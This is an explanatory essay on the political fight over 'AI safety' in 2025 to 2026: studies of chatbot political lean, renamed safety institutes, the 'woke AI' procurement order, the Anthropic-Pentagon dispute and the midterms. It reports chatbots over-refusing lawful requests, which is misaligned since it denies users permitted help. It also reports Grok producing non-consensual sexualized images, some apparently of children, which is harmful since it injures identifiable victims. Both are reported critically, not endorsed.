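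Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided that problem in 2025 by asking people to judge ordinary answers. About 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans noticed the slant. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the weakest in Google's, despite the controversy over Gemini. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the slant.

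Some of the political lean seems to come from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models with this training gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated Americans than models without it did. Rozado found that five models without such training scored near the centre, although their answers were often incoherent. But raters reward helpfulness and good manners as well as safety, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety rules.

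A 2024 result from MIT is awkward for Musk in particular. Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained models to score statements purely by whether they were true, and the models still came to prefer left-leaning political statements, most clearly on climate, energy and labour unions. The preference was weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. The collections of "true" statements may have been slanted, or the models may have learned to associate a certain style with accuracy. Either way, a developer who removed every rule about offence and trained only for truth might still end up with a left-leaning chatbot.

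Developers could help settle whether safeguards make models lean left by publishing political tests of their helpful-only models, the versions without the usual safeguards. If such a version leaned as far left as the finished product, the safeguards could not be the main cause.

All these studies used models that are now old, and companies have worked on the problem since. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for instance, did well on the company's own test of even-handedness, but that test measures whether the model helps both sides equally well, not whether its answers lean to one side when a user asks a question.

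### What the government asked for

The third claim is the weakest, though critics can find support for it. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. Biden's executive order that October called for advice to federal agencies on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. Much legitimate political speech is inflammatory. The advice was for agencies' own use of AI, but companies that want to sell to the government have a reason to build products that follow it.

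So officials did ask for fewer biased outputs, under the heading of safe and trustworthy AI, but it is less clear that they demanded them. The order mainly required developers to report on their most powerful models, including the results of tests by people who try to make a model misbehave. It was concerned with models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control.

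The House staff had reason to worry about the order's wording, which defined this kind of testing broadly enough to include a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". A zealous official might therefore have used a reporting rule about weapons to ask about bias. The staff had less reason to treat the tests that actually took place as an example of this, because NIST reported that the joint American and British examination of OpenAI's o1 dealt with hacking and biology.

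The argument about inspection is that the government tested models for safety, safety includes removing biased opinions, and therefore the government tested models for their opinions. This depends on using "safety" in two senses, frontier safety in the first premise and responsible AI or trust and safety in the second. The ambiguity is not evidence that anybody censored a model, but governments had made the mistake easy by announcing institutes whose official subjects included both weapons and bias. The British institute had even tested whether a model gave poorer teenagers different career advice.

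Direct evidence would be messages like those White House staff sent to Facebook. They would show an official complaining about a chatbot's answer, the company hesitating, and the official hinting at consequences. The House report relied heavily on published policies instead. Three months after publishing it, Jordan was still looking for messages that would prove the charge, and he wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to ask for their communications with the Biden administration about AI.

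### A company's choice and an official's threat

American law treats the company that writes a rule very differently from the official who demands one. Alito, who thought the White House had coerced Facebook, also wrote that private entities such as newspapers "may publish or decline to publish whatever they wish". Five days after *Murthy*, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a majority of the Court applied the same idea to social media feeds and warned against letting governments correct the balance of private speech. These four cases show how much depends on who decides:

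| Case | What it limits | Who decides | Government censorship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot company refuses to write posts on one side of a sports controversy | Opinion | The company | No, though users have reason to complain |
| An official threatens an investigation unless the company changes an answer about vaccines | Opinion | The official, in effect | Yes, under the rule in *Vullo* |
| A government laboratory tests whether a model can help make a virus, and the company decides about release | Nothing directly | The company | No |
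| A law forbids models to give out nerve gas recipes | Technical information | The legislature | A government limit on information, which a court would have to weigh |

The last case is harder than defenders of frontier safety sometimes admit. In 1979 the American government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the suit months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. A person can think the government was right to try and still recognise the order as censorship in the ordinary sense of the word. But the order restricted publication of a weapon's design, not opinions about whether the country should have the weapon.

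Critics have a good reply to the argument that companies are making a private choice. A few companies now supply chatbots to more than a billion people, and they depend on governments for contracts, export permission and leniency in antitrust cases. An official may not need to threaten them, because if the government publishes a list of undesirable outputs, the companies can work out what would please it. A chatbot's refusal can also suppress more than a deletion does. When Facebook removes an essay, the writer still has the text and can post it elsewhere, but someone who relies on a chatbot to help write the essay may never produce it if the chatbot refuses.

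This is a serious argument for competition, published rules and openness about what officials ask of companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's proposals include public disclosure of agencies' communications with companies about speech, and a way for platforms to report pressure. Both would help no matter which party was in power. The argument gives little support to ending tests for biological weapons, because a model might still help someone make a virus even if its developer had a dozen competitors and complete freedom of opinion.

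Defenders of moderation tend to answer every complaint about a one-sided chatbot by saying that the First Amendment binds only the government. That is legally correct, but it doesn't answer a user who was refused help with a lawful argument. Calling the refusal "safety" makes matters worse because it suggests that the user's opinion could injure somebody. The company would be more honest if it said it preferred not to write on the subject.

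It is unclear how far the law protects a chatbot's words. In the *Garcia* case, Judge Conway was not yet prepared to call them speech. If higher courts agreed with her, officials would have more freedom to dictate what chatbots say. Opponents of censorship therefore have reason to hope she was wrong, even if that would make it harder for bereaved families to sue.

Rep. Harriet Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act would let people sue federal employees who use AI to violate their freedom of speech. Her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* says the bill follows a White House request in March 2026 that Congress stop the government from coercing AI providers to alter content for partisan or ideological reasons. The bill is at least right to target officials. Such a rule would also have to bind officials who share Vance's aims, because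 a government that guarantees AI is "free from ideological bias" has to decide which answers are biased and then get a private company to change them.

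## What governments and companies dropped and what they kept

Three days after Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, Britain took the word "safety" out of its institute's name. The United States did the same that June. Since then governments and companies have changed many of their rules as well, and the four kinds of safety work have fared very differently:

| Meaning | Dropped, loosened or delayed | Kept or added |
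|---|---|---|
| Product safety | EU rules for high-risk AI, delayed to December 2027 and August 2028; the proposed AI Liability Directive | The EU's new Product Liability Directive; American chatbot lawsuits; state laws on companion chatbots |
| Trust and safety | Meta's fact-checking in the United States; some of ChatGPT's warnings | Protection of children; new laws against sexual deepfakes |
| Responsible AI | Bias research at the British institute; "AI fairness" in a NIST agreement; Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Anti-discrimination law; fundamental rights in the EU's AI Act; tests for political bias |
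| Frontier safety | "Safety" in two institutes' names; some public reports on what models can do; Anthropic's promise to pause on its own | Government tests for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons; laws in California and New York |

Governments and companies cut responsible AI the most, at least in the United States and Britain. They renamed frontier safety work and became somewhat less open about it, but kept most of its tests.

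### Two institutes with new names

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said its work "won't change" and told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focussed on".

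This was nearly true. The institute's published tests had concentrated on hacking, biology and safeguards since the spring of 2024. But earlier that year its researchers had shown that a language model recommended different careers to richer and poorer teenagers, and they would presumably not run that test now. Kyle wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that others were dealing with bias and free speech (UK Parliament, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about the change (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He had some reason to be, because few other public bodies can examine a model before its release.

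The institute also added a criminal misuse team, set up with the Home Office, partly to study how abusers use AI to make sexual images of children. At a company, trust-and-safety staff would do that work.

The American announcement was much more hostile to the old name. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave his reason in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025): "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the center would ensure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

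Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found this language "somewhat contradictory". The language is also an odd description of the institute, which set no binding standards and could not block a release. Lutnick gave no example of the institute censoring anything.

The center's new tasks looked a lot like the institute's old ones. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called this the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Lutnick added some tasks, including checking foreign AI for hidden backdoors and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation. The list no longer mentioned bias, privacy or loss of control, though loss of control might count as a "demonstrable" risk.

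In the autumn of 2026 the center, which once had "safety" in its name, was renamed again, from CAISI to CAISSI. At the end of September, President Trump had ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Yudkowsky and Bostrom used the same word for the machine they feared. Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the list from June 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI".

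### Tests that fewer people can see

CAISI continued to test models. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions.

The public hears less about the results. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). Two months later the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release the document or the measures it uses, according to Wang (*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details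 under wraps*, 2026). By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

That last claim is too sweeping. NIST's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, after the reported order to stop. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what its user could do without it. The center may have gone quiet mainly about American models.

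There are decent arguments for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a virus could help someone do the same. But the 2024 summaries of Claude and o1 gave scores on hacking challenges without instructions for causing harm, and they let outsiders check what the government was testing for. People who suspect the center of judging models' opinions and people who want to defend it now both have less evidence.

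The center's independence has also become doubtful. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Senate Commerce Committee had feared that a safety office might gradually move from security into politics, and closer supervision by the White House makes that easier under any president.

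### "AI fairness" leaves the NIST agreement

Outside organizations that worked with the American institute had to sign a research agreement. In March 2025 *WIRED* compared a new version with the old one and reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, along with work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from (reprinted in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*). According to the article, members should now prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

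A researcher who worked with the institute and feared reprisals predicted that discriminatory algorithms would go unchecked. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit Eleuther, thought the institute had to rewrite the plan "to continue to exist". *WIRED* was unsure how much the wording would affect anyone's daily work.

Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, objected that the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in what models produce. Her title is a fair reply when researchers are counting errors. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need a theory of justice to find that a product misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. The title is less convincing for a model's pictures of chief executives, because someone has to decide what a fair picture is.

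NIST changed the arrangement again in May 2026, turning the AI Safety Institute Consortium into the NIST AI Consortium, with an emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption. One of its six task groups restarts the old consortium's work on chemical and biological security, which had lapsed for a time despite being a popular subject. Another has "Bias" in its name, but it serves intelligence analysts and covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on models. Misinformation thus returned to NIST's work a year after NIST dropped the labelling of synthetic content.

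### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order about the language models that federal agencies buy. The text is in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
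- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The order's first example plainly refers to Gemini's altered depictions of the founding fathers and Vikings. Trump was blunter at the signing, saying "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

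Few people would object to the first principle, but the second is harder to apply. Brookings asked what a ban on "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice. Suppose a vendor finds that its model suggests lower salaries for women than for men with the same résumés, as Keita and colleagues found with five models, and retrains it to remove the difference. The order counts "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" as part of DEI, so this correction should be welcome. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts that developers should not build in, so a nervous vendor might decide that it is safest not to correct the model.

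The exception for visible judgments makes the order milder than its title. A developer can comply with the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, its specifications or its test results. A model with a slant could therefore qualify if the company is open about it.

### What a vendor has to show

The details came on 11 December 2025 in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). OMB is the White House budget office. Every agency that buys a language model must ask the vendor for at least four things:

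1. an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model;
2. a model, system or data card, such as the long documents that Anthropic and OpenAI publish;
3. tutorials or other guidance for users;
4. a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the chatbot, can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that safety filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. OMB suggests testing with pairs of prompts on political topics, which is how Anthropic measures even-handedness.

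OMB's guidance doesn't set a pass mark for neutrality, so nobody can tell from it whether a model that helps one side of an argument 97% as well as the other is neutral. Vendors mostly have to produce documents, and large developers already publish most of the basic ones. A procurement specialist quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) compared the memo to "an early Christmas gift" because it gave officials a justification for asking vendors harder questions.

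Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment, and they can cancel the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The vendor then pays for removing its model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It does not bind national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them.

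The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, then wrote its own contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised draft, partly over its "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency accepted some of the public comments and issued the clause on 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon sent its buyers a memo on the two principles that month (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

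### A customer or a censor?

According to the order, officials should be slow to interfere with the models that companies sell to private customers, but the government may choose what it buys for itself. By this reasoning, the government doesn't censor a company when it declines to buy its model. This is the order's reply to the obvious objection that an administration opposed to government pressure on chatbots was now applying some.

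The reply works as long as the condition affects only the government's copy. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the work the money paid for. By that reasoning, an agency can specify how its own chatbot answers but has a weaker case for controlling the version everybody else uses. The order is ambiguous on this point because it concerns how companies have "developed" a model, and they usually develop one model for all their customers.

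Companies may apply the condition to their public models anyway, to save money. If a separate federal version would cost a company $50 million a year and changing its one model for everybody would cost $5 million, it will probably change the model for everybody unless it expects to lose more than $45 million in other sales. But if a different system prompt is enough, a federal version costs almost nothing and the public version can stay as it is. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that prompting models to be neutral reduced their slant, so a different prompt might often be enough.

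President Biden's 2023 order requested advice on chatbot outputs that, like Trump's order, concerned the government's own use of AI. Republican investigators still treated Biden's policies as pressure on companies. Trump's order puts its demands into contracts, with cancellation as the penalty, so anyone who thought Biden's advice amounted to censorship, including defenders of Trump's order, ought to be more worried by Trump's. A person who thinks governments may set conditions on the AI they buy can accept both orders.

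### Looser rules and refused visas

Companies were changing their content rules at the same time. Meta had ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025 and loosened its rules on insults about immigration and gender. In February OpenAI rewrote its guidelines for how its models should behave, to put more weight on intellectual freedom and on discussing controversial subjects from several points of view. It also removed some of the warnings ChatGPT showed users. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April, it said they refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for the previous version.

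OpenAI denied that it was trying to please the new administration. Its motives are hard to establish from outside, because fewer refusals also make a better product and users had complained about over-refusal for years. In Meta's case, the timing suggests that politics played some part, and Mark Zuckerberg cited the recent election as a cultural turning point.

Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk under its safety framework and left it to its ordinary usage rules, but kept biological and chemical weapons, hacking and self-improving AI in the framework.

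The American government also acted against people who do moderation work. In May 2025 the State Department announced it would refuse visas to foreigners who censor Americans. That December it sent consular officers a cable about H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to check applicants' résumés and LinkedIn pages for past work in fields such as content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and online safety. They were to find an applicant ineligible if the evidence showed involvement in censoring protected expression in the United States.

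Consular officers are meant to test for involvement in censorship, but they search for job titles. An engineer who spent five years removing videos of child abuse may have the same title as a colleague who removed jokes about vaccines, and an officer with a few minutes per applicant may not find out which work the applicant did.

Later that month the department barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed, a permanent resident of the United States, sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

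### Children and sexual deepfakes

Within days of those bans, users of X discovered that Musk's Grok chatbot would undress people in photographs. They replied to women's pictures and asked it to put the women in a bikini or less, and Grok posted the results in public. Ahmed's organization examined a sample and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

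Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. X first restricted the feature to paying customers, which still let abusers use it if they paid. It then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

Few politicians agreed with him. These pictures have identifiable victims who never consented, and banning them does not suppress any opinion. In Britain, creating such images became an offence in February 2026. In the United States, Trump had already signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including those made with AI, without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Only two members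 of the House of Representatives voted against the act.

The Act does, however, make companies delete content. Civil-liberties groups warned that platforms would take down lawful pictures rather than check each complaint within two days. Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself too, because he said nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, but officials, like anyone else, can abuse a power to demand quick removals.

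The EU went further and banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A July 2026 amendment to its AI Act introduced the ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, giving companies less than five months to comply. The same amendment gave them an extra 16 months to meet the rules for high-risk AI, which cover the fairness of essay marking and hiring software.

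Governments and companies kept protections for children nearly everywhere. Courts kept hearing the chatbot lawsuits, and states kept passing laws for companion chatbots. In December 2025 Trump ordered his officials to draft a national law that would override many state AI laws, but told them to exempt child-safety laws. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Although many of these measures limit what a chatbot may say, few people called them censorship.

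### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If the word "safety" had been the problem, removing it should have calmed the dispute. The largest fight of 2026 suggests otherwise.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude on classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to buy models without ideological "tuning" and without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military work. Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

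The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to do either, and that the law and elected officials, not a supplier, should decide what the military does. Anthropic argued that today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon had a point about democratic control, since few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose the targets. But a manufacturer may also refuse to sell a missile for a use in which it is likely to hit the wrong people, and Anthropic's argument about reliability was an ordinary product safety argument of the same kind.

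On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and called it a "woke" company. Hegseth declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally meant for firms with links to hostile countries. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits on surveillance and weapons. If the limits were similar, they alone can't explain how the government treated Anthropic.

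Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were split. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions concerned diversity or what Claude says about politics. The meaning of "woke" had by then broadened, much as that of "safety" had, until the word could describe a company's reluctance to build autonomous weapons. The order's principle that the government is merely a choosy customer also looks weaker after this episode, because a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere but doesn't usually try to stop the supplier's other customers from doing business with it.

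Conservatives have also complained about Anthropic's restrictions from the customer's point of view. In *Claude shows the future*, published in *The Blaze*, Kendal (2026) argued that AI companies can tilt "markets, speech, and politics" by denying their tools to lawful groups with unpopular views. His worry is reasonable when a company has few competitors. But combined with the Pentagon's argument, his would leave a developer with almost no customer it could turn down.

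### The "AI safety blob"

The comparison with social media moderation also outlasted the old names. The Foundation for Freedom Online, founded by the former State Department official Mike Benz, campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry. Its September 2026 report, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, argues that the people who test advanced models resemble the early trust-and-safety experts. It describes both as partisan groups that claim to care only about safety and use government ties, industry allies and alarming news stories to gain power over technology.

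Its best evidence concerns Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to handle Donald Trump's account without simply banning or restoring it. Facebook could, for example, delay his posts for seven days, or make people watch instructional material and answer questions before they could see a post that broke the rules. Two years later OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee that advised on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. The questions included how a chatbot should treat public figures and disputed opinions. This links platform moderation to chatbot moderation, and someone who found the 2021 proposals patronising could reasonably ask why OpenAI wanted his advice.

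But the grants were about what chatbots should say, which is trust-and-safety work. The report then criticizes the model evaluator METR because its chief executive has supported open borders and because it works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact shows that METR has judged a model's opinions. The chief executive's views on immigration also have no bearing on the accuracy of METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

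The report's argument about money is stronger. Some investors in AI companies also support the organizations that assess them, and some of the same people want the law to require evaluators inside those companies. Outsiders should want to know who pays an evaluator and who can dismiss it. The same questions apply to accountants and crash testers. The usual safeguards are disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules, which would help whatever the evaluators' politics.

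The Foundation also warns that whoever defines "safe" AI gains influence over what these tools say. That would be true of an evaluator who scored answers about elections, but hardly of one who checks whether a model can break into a company's network. The report conflates the two, as the House staff did in 2024, even though the American institute had dropped "safety" from its name more than a year before the report came out.

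### The midterm elections

Voters seem to have heard little of this quarrel. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned before the November 2026 elections on lost jobs, on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. Almost anyone would count children's use of chatbots as a safety matter. Jobs and electricity bills fall outside all four kinds of safety work, although Harris's "full spectrum" might have covered them.

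The parties differed more over what to do. At the end of September Trump had brought technology executives to the White House to sign a voluntary framework for policing themselves. Some Republicans wanted much more. Senator Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed two bills. One would keep chatbot companions away from minors, and the other would make developers submit their most advanced models for government testing, including for loss of control. The title of the second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, describes this work without using the word "safety".

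Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that groups campaigning for safety rules did well and the industry's groups did badly. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any bill would still normally need to be signed by the president, whose officials now speak of super intelligence.
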